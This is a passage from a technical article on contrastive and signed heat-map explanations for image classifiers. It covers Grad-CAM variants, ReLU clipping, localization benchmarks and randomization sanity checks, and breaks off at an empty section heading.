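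| Explanation of "husky" | Head | Collar | Snow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signed map | 6 | 2 | −5 |
| Mean contrast | 2 | 3.5 | −6 |
| Max contrast | 0 | 5 | −6 |
| Weighted contrast | 1.1 | 4.2 | −6 |

Max contrast leaves out the fox, so it doesn't show that the head helped to rule the fox out. In one of Wang and Wang's bird photographs, the head supported both the most probable class, the groove-billed ani, and the third most probable, the shiny cowbird. Weighted contrast showed that the head supported the cowbird more, but max contrast didn't, because it compared the ani only with the runner-up.

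Mean contrast has the opposite fault, because it gives an implausible class as much weight as a close rival. With 200 bird species, the attributions to the other 199 largely cancel, leaving a tiny average. The resulting maps looked almost the same as ordinary Grad-CAM maps. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated the comparison with their own code and got the same result.

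Weighted contrast seems the best default, but it combines the rival classes, so a negative value means that a region supported them on balance without showing which one. For a question about one particular rival, subtracting only that class's score gives a clearer answer.

### Why weighted contrast explains the probability

Computing weighted contrast from its definition takes a separate map for every class, but for gradient methods there is a shortcut. The softmax probability p(t) rises with the score of its own class and falls with the scores of the others:

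∂p(t)/∂S(t) = p(t)(1 − p(t))

∂p(t)/∂S(s) = −p(t)p(s), for any other class s

By the chain rule, the gradient of p(t) with respect to the image is the sum of the score gradients, each multiplied by its factor. Since p(s)/(1 − p(t)) is the same number as αₛ, a common factor can be taken out:

∇p(t) = p(t)(1 − p(t)) [∇S(t) − Σ αₛ∇S(s)]

The expression in square brackets is the weighted contrast of the gradients. The factor in front is the same for every pixel and never negative, so it affects only the scale. A single backward pass from the probability therefore produces the same map as combining the maps of all the classes.

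When the network is very confident, as it was about the axolotl, this factor is so small that rounding errors can dominate the map. Backpropagating from the log-odds, log(p(t)/(1 − p(t))), avoids this because their gradient is exactly the expression in square brackets.

Eriksson and colleagues point out that backpropagating from the probability was already common and that even the Grad-CAM paper mentions it. They see Wang and Wang's main contribution as showing what this practice computes. That matters because many users don't know whether they are explaining the probability or the score. Integrated Gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path from a neutral image to the real one, was designed to explain probabilities. But PyTorch classifiers usually leave out the softmax, so popular implementations of the method often explain the score instead.

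Wang and Wang tested the difference by changing pixels very slightly in the direction that each type of gradient map indicated, using nine networks and 50,000 photographs. Weighted contrast raised the target class's probability and the accuracy more than the other maps did. Changes in the class score did not match changes in either. In the replication, too, ordinary gradients and mean contrast mostly raised the score, while max and weighted contrast raised the probability and the accuracy. The replication also found an error in a published equation and a step limit three times as large as the reported one. But as Eriksson and colleagues note, a method that follows the gradient of the probability is bound to do well when success is measured by probability. The experiment confirms that a class's score can change without a matching change in its probability, but it is weak evidence that the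 maps that raise the probability are better explanations.

Contrast also adds little when no other class has a substantial probability. Wang and Wang showed maps only for images in which the second class had a probability above 10%. In the replication, ordinary and weighted Grad-CAM maps for the predicted class did not visibly differ when the second class had a probability close to zero. In such cases, the remaining probability is spread over many unlikely classes, whose attributions tend to cancel. Attributions to the predicted class were also three to four times as large as those to the other classes.

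When the explained class scored far below the winner, however, nearly all the weight falls on the winner, so weighted contrast is almost the same as subtracting the winner's map. An engineer investigating a confident mistake should therefore explain the correct class, or subtract the two classes directly.

### Why the sign has to survive until the subtraction

Before ReLU is applied, subtracting one class's Grad-CAM map from another's gives the map for the difference of their scores, because averaging gradients and taking a weighted sum of feature maps are linear operations. ReLU isn't linear, so subtracting clipped maps can give the wrong result. Subtracting the clipped wolf map (6, 0, 1) from the clipped husky map (6, 2, 0) gives (0, 2, −1) instead of the correct (0, 5, −6). The values from the clipped maps sum to +1, which wrongly implies that "husky" scored higher than "wolf", when the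 correct sum is −1.

Wang and Wang therefore drop Grad-CAM's final ReLU and treat negative areas as part of the contrast. Eriksson and colleagues did the same in their replication, but found that the negative areas of ordinary Grad-CAM maps were much larger than the positive ones in every image they showed, the opposite of what Wang and Wang had reported. They suspect the two teams drew the maps differently, but the original paper did not describe its method for this in detail. It is therefore unclear how much of a typical map the ReLU removes.

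Other methods need different changes. The replication removed the absolute values from FullGrad, which made it linear, but the resulting maps were entirely negative. They looked contrastive only after rescaling, which moved the zero point and so changed what the colours meant.

*Finer-CAM* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) runs Grad-CAM on S(t) − γS(s), where s is a class similar to t, and still applies a ReLU to the result. By default, it averages the comparisons with three similar classes and sets γ to 0.6. One example in the paper uses the blue grosbeak and the grandala, two blue birds that differ mainly in the colour of their wings. Grad-CAM highlighted the body for both species, while Finer-CAM highlighted the wings.

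With γ = 0, Finer-CAM is ordinary Grad-CAM, and higher values bring out finer details. Only γ = 1 gives a true difference of scores. At γ = 0.6, the husky map is 2.4, 3.8, −5.6 before clipping, so the head still appears as evidence for "husky". The shift argument still applies too, because 40% of any amount added to both classes remains after the subtraction.

### Contrast in methods that pass back only positive values

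The first contrastive methods were attempts to repair positive-only propagation. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016) proposed a method that follows the same z⁺ rule as LRP but interprets the shares as probabilities. In a picture of a zebra and an elephant, its map for "elephant" also highlighted the zebra.

Their remedy, contrastive excitation backpropagation, adds an imaginary "non-elephant" output whose weights are those of "elephant" with the signs reversed. The method calculates the shares that each output passes to the layer below and subtracts one set from the other. It then sends the difference down by the usual rule and sets negative values in the final map to zero. The new map highlighted the elephant much more clearly.

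This method defines "non-elephant" using only the elephant's own weights, so it doesn't compare two classes, despite its name. It restores the top layer's evidence against a class. If we treat the husky example as a single-layer network, the head has 0.75 of the positive share, the collar has 0.25, and the snow has the entire negative share. The difference is 0.75 for the head, 0.25 for the collar and −1 for the snow. Clipping changes the snow's value to 0, which gives the ordinary clipped husky map on another scale.

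Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018) adapted the idea to LRP in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*. Their contrastive LRP computes one map for the class and one for its opposite, subtracts the second from the first, and keeps only the positive values. The opposite can again be the class with reversed weights, or all the other classes, with the explained score divided equally among them. The second version does compare classes and resembles mean contrast. Both maps distribute the same total, so they don't need rescaling before the subtraction.

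Sixt and colleagues object that positive-only maps converge towards a single pattern, and that subtracting one from another does not solve this. If two maps have the same total and almost the same pattern, their difference is almost zero everywhere. In the two-neuron example with positive matrices, the difference after five layers is (0.00032, −0.00032), which looks like a strong contrast on the screen once it is rescaled. In VGG-16, they subtracted the z⁺ map for "King Charles spaniel" from the one for "Persian cat" and found a similarly tiny difference. They concede that contrastive excitation backpropagation makes the maps more sensitive to the class, but expect the problem to return in networks with more fully connected layers.

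This objection is consistent with the pictures in which contrastive LRP separated zebras from elephants. Convolutional networks keep distant positions apart for several layers, so a small difference can still show which animal belongs to which class. Finer distinctions within one animal are harder, and Gu and colleagues report that their maps for similar classes remain similar. A useful contrast requires linearity, which positive-only propagation has once the image is fixed, but it also requires the differences in the signal to reach the pixels intact.

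### Contrast-CAM, CASE and DiffCAM

Three methods based on class activation mapping avoid this problem because they don't use positive-only propagation, but they define contrast in very different ways.

Prabhushankar, Kwon and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks*, replaced the class score in Grad-CAM with a training loss. To explain why a network predicted class P rather than class Q, their method, later called Contrast-CAM, backpropagates the cross-entropy loss that would apply if Q were the correct label. This loss is −log p(Q), and its gradient is

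(1 − p(Q)) [Σ αₛ∇S(s) − ∇S(Q)]

where the sum runs over all classes except Q. Apart from its scale, this is the weighted contrast for Q with the sign reversed. P enters the formula only as one of the alternatives, although it will usually have the largest weight. For "why wolf, rather than husky?", the values are 0, −3.7 and 4.4, which is the wolf-minus-husky map multiplied by 0.73.

In a picture of a spoonbill, ordinary Grad-CAM highlighted the bird's body, while the contrast with "flamingo" highlighted its neck, which is shorter and less curved than a flamingo's. Many contrasts are less informative. When Prabhushankar and colleagues contrasted "bull mastiff" with each of the 999 other classes, most of the maps highlighted the dog's face. Asking why the network didn't predict "golf ball" or "minibus" gives much the same map as asking why it predicted "bull mastiff", but the contrast with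 "boxer", a similar breed, highlighted the snout.

Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, choose the rivals from the network's past mistakes. Their method looks up the three classes that the network most often confuses with the target on a separate set of images, and averages their gradients. It then removes from the target's gradient g the part that points in the same direction as this average, ḡ:

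g⊥ = g − (⟨g, ḡ⟩ / ‖ḡ‖²) ḡ

Here ⟨g, ḡ⟩ is the inner product and ‖ḡ‖² is the squared length of ḡ. The remaining steps are those of Grad-CAM, ending with a ReLU. If g and ḡ pointed in exactly the same direction, the map would be zero everywhere, but none of 4,774 maps came close to this.

CASE removes a direction, which differs from subtracting a score. If "wolf" is the only rival and the contributions stand in for the gradients, the inner product is 25 and the squared length is 46, so CASE subtracts 0.54 times the wolf map, leaving 2.7, 3.6 and −5.5. As in Finer-CAM, the head is dimmer but still counts for "husky", although it favoured neither class. CASE also uses the target's usual rivals, which may not include the runner-up for a particular image. It is therefore better suited to finding what is distinctive about a class than to explaining the margin between two scores.

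Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *DiffCAM*, compare images instead of scores. Their method averages each feature map of the image into a list of numbers, z, and does the same for a group of reference images, for example pictures of huskies. It then looks for the direction in which z lies furthest from the reference group's average μ, relative to how much the group itself varies. The solution is

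w = V⁻¹(z − μ)

where V measures the variation within the group. The map is the sum of the feature maps with these weights, and the formula has no ReLU.

To motivate DiffCAM, Li and colleagues describe a model that predicts whether students pass a language test, mainly from their writing scores. One student fails despite writing as well as the average student who passes. Grad-CAM would highlight writing because the model is most sensitive to it, whereas DiffCAM would highlight reading, where the student falls short of those who passed.

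That is a sensible answer to how this student differs from the others. But the weights w don't depend on the classifier's own weights, so DiffCAM can highlight a feature that had no effect on either class score. If most pictures of huskies in the reference group had no snow, DiffCAM could highlight the snow even if the classifier ignored it. A negative weight means that the image has less of a feature than the reference images do, not that the feature lowered a class score. An advantage of DiffCAM is that it also works with networks that have no classes.

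### What clipping removes from a contrast

Most of these methods set negative values to zero at the end. The 2020 description of Contrast-CAM doesn't mention this step, but *Explanatory Paradigms in Neural Networks* (2022) includes it in the formula as a ReLU. The table applies each method to "husky", with "wolf" as the only other class and the three regions as the inputs of a single layer.

| Method | Head, collar, snow before clipping | After clipping |
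| --- | --- | --- |
| Difference of scores | 0, 5, −6 | 0, 5, 0 |
| Contrast-CAM | 0, 1.3, −1.6 | 0, 1.3, 0 |
| Finer-CAM | 2.4, 3.8, −5.6 | 2.4, 3.8, 0 |
| CASE | 2.7, 3.6, −5.5 | 2.7, 3.6, 0 |
| Contrastive excitation backpropagation | 0.75, 0.25, −1 | 0.75, 0.25, 0 |
| Contrastive LRP, against other classes | −0.32, 0.75, −0.43 | 0, 0.75, 0 |

In every row, clipping removes the snow, which decided the outcome. In a contrast between two classes, the negative regions favour the rival, so a clipped map can't show why the rival won or how close it came. Contrastive LRP understates the snow even before clipping, because the z⁺ rule discards the snow's contribution of −5 to "husky".

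A second clipped map can show what the first one leaves out, as Grad-CAM's counterfactual maps do. In the example, the map for "wolf" minus "husky" has the values 0, 0 and 6. Keeping the negative values in a single map is simpler. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) keeps them, although it divides the difference between two class scores among visual concepts extracted from the network instead of among regions. The sign of each value shows which of the two classes the concept favoured.

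Even an unclipped contrast doesn't show evidence that supports both classes equally. The head has a value of 0, as would a patch of background that affected neither score, but removing the head would lower both scores by 6, and a third class might then win. The two signed maps show how much the head adds to each score, and subtracting one map from the other gives the contrast.

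## Localization benchmarks and the case for clipping

Selvaraju and colleagues clipped Grad-CAM's maps for two reasons. They wanted to show only the features with a positive influence on the explained class, meaning those that would raise its score if they were stronger. They also expected negative regions to belong mostly to other classes in the picture. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the dog probably lowers the score for "cat", so leaving it out should help the map locate the cat. The researchers report that unclipped maps sometimes highlighted more than the explained class.

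Users can legitimately choose to see only the supporting evidence, but whether negative regions belong to other objects is a factual question. Selvaraju and colleagues support the claim that they do mainly with a localization benchmark, which measures how well a heat map coincides with the labelled object.

### The ablation on ImageNet

In an ablation study, researchers change one part of a method at a time and measure the effect. Selvaraju and colleagues ran one using a VGG-16 network and the validation images from the 2015 ImageNet localization challenge. They turned each heat map into a box and compared it with the box annotators drew around the object. The top-1 localization error is the share of images for which the network's top class or the box is wrong.

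| Variant | Top-1 localization error |
| --- | --- |
| Grad-CAM | 59.65% |
| Without the final ReLU | 74.98% |
| Absolute value of each gradient | 58.19% |
| Maximum gradient instead of the average | 59.96% |
| Guided ReLU in the backward pass | 59.14% |
| Deconvolution ReLU in the backward pass | 83.95% |

Removing the final ReLU raised the localization error by 15.3 points. The network made the same classification mistakes in every variant, so the whole difference comes from the boxes.

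The deconvolution ReLU blocks negative gradients, as guided backpropagation does, but lets gradients through neurons that were inactive for the picture. The guided variant had the second-lowest error in the table and the deconvolution variant had the highest, so discarding negative values doesn't reliably improve localization.

### From a heat map to a box

Selvaraju and colleagues keep every pixel above 15% of the map's maximum and draw a box around the largest connected group of these pixels. The benchmark then divides the area this box shares with the annotators' box by the total area the two cover. This ratio, called intersection over union, has to be at least 0.5.

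It isn't obvious why the ReLU should matter here. The husky map has a maximum of 6, so the threshold is 0.9. The snow is below the threshold at −5 and stays below it when clipping raises it to 0. Clipping can move the edges of the box by a fraction of a grid cell, because enlarging a coarse map blends neighbouring values.

The ReLU matters much more if the software first stretches the map to run from 0 to 1, which researchers call min-max normalization:

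M′ = (M − min M) / (max M − min M)

Suppose the husky picture also contains a patch of sky that had no effect on the score.

| | Head | Collar | Sky | Snow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signed map | 6 | 2 | 0 | −5 |
| Signed map, rescaled | 1 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Clipped map, rescaled | 1 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |

At a threshold of 0.15, the sky counts as part of the husky on the signed map but not on the clipped one. If most of the background contributes little, a single strongly negative patch can expand the bounding box to cover nearly the whole image.

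In *Normalization Matters in Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, Kim, Choe and colleagues (2021) found that under min-max normalization, maps with unusually low minimum values often produced boxes that covered the entire image. For one network trained on bird photographs, localization failed on almost every picture whose map had a minimum below −0.07. Dividing each map by its maximum instead, which in effect ignores negative values, avoided the problem.

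Selvaraju and colleagues don't say how they rescaled their unclipped maps. Min-max normalization would explain the large increase in error, but applying the 15% threshold to the raw values would not.

The signed map still contains everything needed to draw the better box. On the rescaled husky map, a threshold of 0.54 selects the same regions as a threshold of 0.15 on the clipped map. If the snow had contributed −1, the matching threshold would be 0.27, so no single threshold works for both images. The ablation therefore shows that a fixed threshold can work badly on maps with negative values, but not that those values are wrong.

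Other results support this reading. When Kim and colleagues chose the best threshold for each set-up, ignoring negative values raised CAM's average score on ImageNet only from 62.4 to 63.5. The score is the percentage of correct boxes, averaged over three levels of required overlap. The Grad-CAM paper also compares Grad-CAM with CAM, which has no ReLU. The localization error was 56.5% for Grad-CAM, this time with ten crops of each picture instead of one, and 57.2% for CAM, whose network misclassified more pictures. These figures imply that, among correctly classified pictures, the box was right for 62% with Grad-CAM and 64% with CAM. The networks differed, so this isn't a clean test of the ReLU, but it does show that unclipped maps can locate objects well.

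Fixed thresholds have misled researchers about other methods too. *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (Choe, Oh and colleagues, 2020) re-examined five methods that were reported to improve greatly on CAM. When each method used its best threshold and had the same amount of data for tuning, none was much better than CAM. *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2020) also warns that a fixed threshold can make a method appear to improve when its maps are no better.

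The advantage of Grad-CAM++ over Grad-CAM also depends on the threshold. On PASCAL VOC photographs, *Grad-CAM++* reports overlap scores of 0.34 for Grad-CAM++ and 0.33 for Grad-CAM with every non-zero pixel counted, but 0.28 and 0.16 with only pixels above half the maximum. Lerma and Lucas attribute most of the method's advantage to its removal of negative gradients. On their measure of relative performance, where 1 means that two methods do equally well, Grad-CAM++ scored 1.24 and 1.27 against ordinary Grad-CAM, and Grad-CAM with only positive gradients scored 1.16 and 1.25.

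### Evidence against a class can lie on the object

Better thresholds don't explain all the benefits of clipping, at least when it happens before the sum. Oh and Noh (2025), in *Beyond Softmax*, tested this on ImageNet by setting negative feature-map weights to zero. With the best threshold for each version, the score rose by 1.7 points for Grad-CAM on both VGG-16 and ResNet-50, and by 5 and 9 points for CAM on the same two networks. With a fixed threshold, Grad-CAM on ResNet-50 became slightly worse, and the other three combinations improved.

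A softmax network's predictions don't determine the signs of its weights, so Oh and Noh trained a second output layer that makes a separate yes-or-no decision for each class. In this layer, a negative weight means evidence against the class. They still discarded the negative weights, because this gave better bounding boxes.

Bae, Noh and Kim (2020), in *Rethinking Class Activation Mapping for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, explain why clipping improves localization. They split the feature maps into those with positive and those with negative weights for the correct class, and measured how much of each group's activated area lay inside the annotators' boxes. The two distributions were almost identical on both ImageNet and a set of bird photographs, which suggests that negative evidence does not come mainly from the background or from other objects.

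Bae and colleagues give the example of a feature map that responds to cats' bodies. It has a positive weight for "cat" and a negative one for "dog", but it also responds to dogs' bodies because they look like cats' bodies. In a picture of a dog, it therefore lowers the "dog" score at the dog's body. The CAM is bright at the head and dim at the body, so the bounding box is too small. Setting the negative weight to zero brightens the body and enlarges the box.

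This result partly contradicts the assumption behind Grad-CAM's ReLU. Bae and colleagues looked at individual feature maps, whereas Grad-CAM clips the total at each position, and the positions with negative totals may still lie mostly outside the object. But the dog's body did count against "dog" in this network, and methods that clip weights or gradients before summing get a better box by discarding that information.

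Deleting weak evidence in favour of a class also improves results on the benchmark. Kim and colleagues got their best results on bird photographs by subtracting a value from the whole map so that the lowest 45% to 60% of positions fell to zero or below. The value was positive, so this removed some regions that had raised the class score. That makes sense for drawing a tight box around a bird, but it is unrelated to whether evidence counts for or against a class.

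### Locating an object and explaining a score

A heat map can be faithful to the network and still locate the object badly. Choe and colleagues give the example of ducks, which people usually photograph on water. The ducks' feet are seldom visible, so water is a better clue to the label "duck" than feet are. They prove that if any part of the background is more strongly associated with the class than some part of the object, no threshold can perfectly separate the object from the background, even if the map shows the exact probability of the class given each patch. A map of a network that relies on water should highlight the water, and the benchmark would count this as a mistake.

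A map can also localize objects well while misrepresenting the model's evidence. In the ablation, taking the absolute value of each gradient gave the lowest localization error, even though it turns evidence against the class into evidence for it. In the earlier example, two feature maps with weights of +3 and −8 respond to the snow. With absolute values, the snow would contribute +11 to the husky map instead of −5. If localization measured faithfulness, this variant should have done worse than ordinary Grad-CAM.

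Selvaraju and colleagues did not adopt it. They thought its maps looked a bit worse, and they pointed out that most ImageNet pictures contain only one class, so the benchmark doesn't fully measure whether a method can tell classes apart. They similarly observed that the guided ReLU slightly improved localization but made the maps less specific to the class. When there is only one labelled object, a method can score well by highlighting whatever stands out, regardless of the class it is explaining. This also weakens the benchmark as evidence for the ReLU, because few of its pictures contain a second object that clipping should remove.

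Another experiment in the Grad-CAM paper shows that a map can locate an object correctly and still reveal little about the network's output. Selvaraju and colleagues made tiny changes to a picture of a boxer dog and a cat until VGG-16 classified it as an airliner with a probability above 0.9999. The probability of "boxer" fell from 0.40 to about 10⁻²⁰, but Grad-CAM still located both animals correctly. They present this as robustness, which it is for locating animals, but the map for "boxer" doesn't show that the network has all but ruled the class out. The probability could have fallen because of new evidence against "boxer", a much higher score for "airliner", or both, and a clipped map of one class can show neither cause.

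Selvaraju and colleagues also tested faithfulness separately. They covered patches of 2,510 images, recorded how much the class score changed each time, and compared these changes with the heat maps. The rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.208 for CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation. This would have been a good way to test the ReLU, because covering a patch can also raise the score, and an unclipped map could have been used to predict where. But their ablation table reports only localization errors, and neither their pointing game nor their user studies compared clipped maps with unclipped ones.

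### The map made by reversing the gradients

Selvaraju and colleagues did offer a way to see the negative regions, called the counterfactual map. They say that removing the regions it highlights would make the network more confident in the class.

As in the husky example, this map always contains exactly what the ReLU removes from the ordinary one. Write S(i, j) = Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(i, j) for the map before clipping. Reversing the gradients changes each weight from αₖ to −αₖ, so the sum becomes −S. The two maps are

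L⁺ = ReLU(S) and L⁻ = ReLU(−S)

At every position, at least one of them is zero. If S is positive, L⁺ equals S and L⁻ is 0; if S is negative, L⁺ is 0 and L⁻ equals −S. In both cases,

L⁺ − L⁻ = S

Together, the two maps contain all the information in the signed map, and computing the second does not require running the network again.

The same subtraction works for Grad-CAM with only positive gradients, and the pair of maps contains more information. The average of the positive gradients minus the average size of the negative ones is the ordinary average. Activations are never negative after a ReLU, so the final clipping removes nothing from either map. For "husky", the snow would have a value of 3 in the first map and 8 in the second. The difference is again −5, but the user can also see that the snow contained evidence both for and against "husky".

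Rescaling each map separately destroys much of this. A shorter paper by Selvaraju and colleagues mentions that Grad-CAM maps are normalized for display, and software usually does this one map at a time. The husky map of 6, 2, 0 becomes 1, 0.33, 0, and its counterfactual map of 0, 0, 5 becomes 0, 0, 1. If the snow had contributed only −0.5, both pictures would look the same, but "husky" would score 7.5 and easily beat "wolf" instead of losing to it. Dividing both maps by the same number preserves their relative strength.

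A counterfactual map shows what lowered the class score, which isn't always what lowered the probability. Removing the snow does raise the probability of "husky", but removing evidence that lowers every class score equally leaves the probabilities unchanged.

### Negative evidence in tissue images

Information about where a class is absent can also improve localization. *Combinational Class Activation Maps for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2019) reports that maps for the least probable classes tend to highlight the background, and combines these maps with those for probable classes to find the object.

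Belharbi and colleagues (2022), in *Negative Evidence Matters in Interpretable Histology Image Classification*, applied a related idea to microscope images of tissue, where regions of interest often resemble their surroundings in colour and texture. They froze a trained classifier's weights and added a second network that divides the image into regions of interest and background. At each training step, they picked one pixel per image as an example of a region of interest, favouring high values in the classifier's CAM, and one as an example of background, favouring low values. If the training set included images with no region of interest, such as normal tissue in a cancer dataset, the network learned to label all their pixels as background.

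Belharbi and colleagues scored the maps by pixel average precision, which summarises over all thresholds what share of the highlighted pixels are relevant and what share of the relevant pixels the map highlights. The table gives averages over three types of network.

| Training examples | Colon tissue | Lymph-node tissue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (original CAM maps) | 61.1 | 33.8 |
| Relevant pixels | 71.9 | 35.1 |
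| Relevant and background pixels | 77.8 | 34.5 |
| The same, plus images without any region of interest | – | 58.9 |

The background pixels helped on colon tissue, but nearly all of the gain came from one network, Inception, whose score rose from 53.3 to 70.1. On lymph-node tissue, the background pixels made the average slightly worse, and the large improvement came from the images of normal tissue, which the colon dataset did not have.

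Belharbi and colleagues use "negative evidence" to mean pixels with low values in a map rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and images known to contain no region of interest, rather than evidence against a class. A pixel can have a low value because it lowered the class score or because it hardly affected the score, and the training treats both as background. The classifier stays the same, while the second network also learns to outline tissue. Its maps locate glands and tumours better, but they don't show which parts of the tissue counted against the diagnosis.

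## Tests that change the explained class or the network's weights

Localization benchmarks rarely show whether a heat map depends on the class it is meant to explain, but two other tests can. In the first, researchers keep the picture and the network but compute the map for a different class. In the second, they keep the picture and the class but replace some or all of the network's weights with random numbers. Both changes normally alter the score that the map explains, so the map should change too.

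### Explaining a different class

Khakzar and colleagues ran the first test on VGG-16 with photographs from PASCAL VOC. For each image, they compared the maps for the highest- and lowest-scoring classes. They computed the correlations mentioned earlier from the edge patterns in these maps rather than from individual pixels.

Their other measure was the pointing game, in which a method scores a hit if the brightest point of its map for a class lies on an object of that class. They used only pictures with several classes and computed a map for each class present. They also invented a restricted version that uses only the map for the top-scoring class and checks its brightest point against every labelled object.

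Suppose a picture shows a cat and a dog, and the network gives "cat" the higher score. A perfect method points to the cat for "cat" and to the dog for "dog", so it scores 100% in the ordinary game. In the restricted game it has to use the cat map for both animals, so it scores 50%. A method that always points to the cat scores 50% in both games. The useful measure is therefore how far a method's score falls from the ordinary game to the restricted one, since a low restricted score is not itself a fault.

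| Method | Correlation between classes | Pointing game (%) | Restricted version (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grad-CAM | 0.03 | 74.1 | 48.9 |
| Grad-CAM with positive aggregation | 0.69 | 60.4 | 58.1 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.37 | 66.2 | 54.1 |
| FullGrad | 0.48 | 58.4 | 50.5 |
| Plain gradients | 0.44 | 52.7 | 45.1 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.99 | 48.7 | 47.5 |
| LRP, basic signed rule | 0.59 | 51.1 | 44.2 |
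| LRP, z⁺ rule | 0.99 | 50.6 | 50.0 |
| RectGrad, modified to keep large negative values | 0.72 | 59.5 | 53.8 |
| RectGrad | 0.99 | 51.2 | 50.0 |

Grad-CAM's score falls by 25 points, but it falls by only 2 in the positive-aggregation version, for which Khakzar and colleagues took absolute values before the sum. Ordinary Grad-CAM already includes the final ReLU, so the loss of class sensitivity must come from discarding the sign before the sum rather than from clipping the finished map.

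The methods that carry a signal back to the pixels show the same pattern. Guided backpropagation differs from plain gradients only in that it blocks negative gradients, which raises the correlation from 0.44 to 0.99. RectGrad lets a gradient through a neuron only if the gradient times the neuron's activation exceeds a threshold, which excludes every negative product. When Khakzar and colleagues applied the threshold to the product's absolute value instead, the correlation fell from 0.99 to 0.72. The z⁺ rule scored 50.6% and 50.0%, about what a method would score by always pointing to the same object in pictures that contain two objects.

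Positive aggregation also makes maps from earlier layers look better than they are. At those layers, ordinary Grad-CAM gives arbitrary-looking maps, whereas the version with absolute values gives sharp silhouettes that look like higher-resolution explanations. But the correlation between its maps for different classes rises to between 0.94 and 0.99.

A low correlation does not by itself show that a map follows the class. Grad-CAM++ had a correlation of only 0.23 on the fourth of VGG-16's five convolutional blocks, but it scored 36.3% in the ordinary pointing game and 37.1% in the restricted one. Khakzar and colleagues put the low correlation down to arbitrary bright patches. They also warn that plain gradient maps look much the same for different classes in many images, despite the correlation of 0.44. Keeping the sign removes one cause of class insensitivity, but the map may still be too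 noisy to show a difference between classes.

### Close rivals are harder to tell apart

Grad-CAM's correlation of 0.03 comes from comparing the maps for the most and least favoured classes, which is an easy test. If the object in the picture lowers the score of the least favoured class, the ReLU removes the object from that class's map, and this alone could make the two maps look different.

Clipping can have the opposite effect when the classes are close rivals. In the husky example, the correlation between the signed maps for "husky" and "wolf" is 0.42. Clipping the finished maps raises it to 0.88, because much of the difference was in the negative values. Dropping negative weights before summing raises it to 0.96.

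Williamson and colleagues tested this harder case on five methods of the CAM family, using four convolutional networks and two sets of photographs. For each image, they measured how much the brightest 5% of pixels overlapped between the maps for the two highest-scoring classes. A method passed if a statistical test showed that the median overlap was below 50%. Most methods failed, and in their main example Grad-CAM produced nearly identical maps for the two classes.

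This result limits what one can conclude from the 0.03, but a large overlap doesn't prove that a map is wrong. The network may use the same region for both classes, as it does with the head in the husky example, and the overlap test can't distinguish this from a method that ignores the class. The test does show that Grad-CAM is a poor tool for seeing why one class scored higher than a close rival.

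### Random classes and random signals

Sixt and colleagues' random-logit test compares the map for the correct class with the map for a randomly chosen class. They used 200 validation images and measured similarity with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which equals 1 for identical images. The methods that converge in their analysis, including guided backpropagation and the z⁺ rule, scored very close to 1. All the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8.

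Their second measurement, cosine similarity convergence, passes random positive and negative relevances down from an upper layer and checks whether the results align. It doesn't involve classes, so it avoids the problem of two classes that depend on the same region. The researchers followed 1,000 paths, using five random lists for each image.

In convolutional layers, the similarity was computed separately at each position, so the measure does not capture coarse differences in brightness between regions, which can still depend on the class.

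Guided backpropagation and RectGrad also reached a similarity of at least 0.99. The alpha-beta rule with α = 5 and β = 4 converged considerably on ResNet-50, although it had converged less strongly on VGG-16. When LRP used the basic rule in VGG-16's dense layers and an alpha-beta rule in the convolutional ones, convergence began only in the convolutional layers, which shows that the information disappears there.

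Sixt and colleagues suggest another reason, besides the shortage of test images with several classes, why few people had noticed the problem. Nobody knows what the correct map looks like, so it is easy to blame the network for a strange one. They also point out that these maps emphasise contours, although earlier research had found that convolutional networks rely more on texture. For example, a network may classify a cat-shaped figure with elephant skin as an elephant. A clean outline looks convincing to people even though the network may not have used it.

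The Alzheimer's scans that Sixt and colleagues cite as a harmless case come from a study that used the z⁺ rule. If its maps had fully converged, they would have looked the same whether the network classified the patients as having Alzheimer's or as healthy. A doctor could use such maps to see where the network found features, but not to check a diagnosis.

### Randomizing the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) ran the second test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the weights of Inception v3, an image classifier, with random values in 17 cumulative steps from the output to the input, a procedure called cascading randomization. In other runs they randomized a single layer and kept the trained weights in the rest. They also trained smaller networks on images with shuffled labels until the networks had memorized more than 95% of the labels, then compared the resulting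 maps with those of networks trained on the correct labels.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" concluded that plain gradients and Grad-CAM pass its tests, while guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM fail. The maps from the failing methods resembled the output of an edge detector, an image filter that uses no trained network. Even when a network had been trained on random labels, guided backpropagation gave positive values to most of a handwritten digit.

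The guided maps failed less completely than first reported. Sixt and colleagues confirmed that a bug in the original code had kept these maps identical when early layers were randomized, but they still found that the maps hardly changed when the later layers were randomized. Grad-CAM's pass depends on the measure, since its SSIM scores on Inception v3 were about as high as those of guided backpropagation.

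After Adebayo and colleagues randomized the network's weights, the maps from Integrated Gradients and from a simpler method that multiplies each pixel by its gradient still looked like the originals when displayed as absolute values. When they kept the signs, the rank correlation with the original maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. For example, if two pixels have the values 9 and 1 and the gradients 0.5 and −0.4, their attributions are 4.5 and −0.4. Random gradients of −0.6 and 0.3 give −5.4 and 0.3. The first attribution has the larger magnitude both times because the first pixel is brighter, but both signs have changed. Taking absolute values removes the signs, which are the part of the map that depends on what the network learned.

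Khakzar and colleagues repeated the cascade on VGG-16 with 1,000 ImageNet pictures. RectGrad and the z⁺ rule were as insensitive as guided backpropagation, while the versions that kept negative values were sensitive. Grad-CAM with positive aggregation also hardly changed. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) similarly reports that every method it tested without modified gradients was sensitive to randomization.

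### Objections to randomization tests

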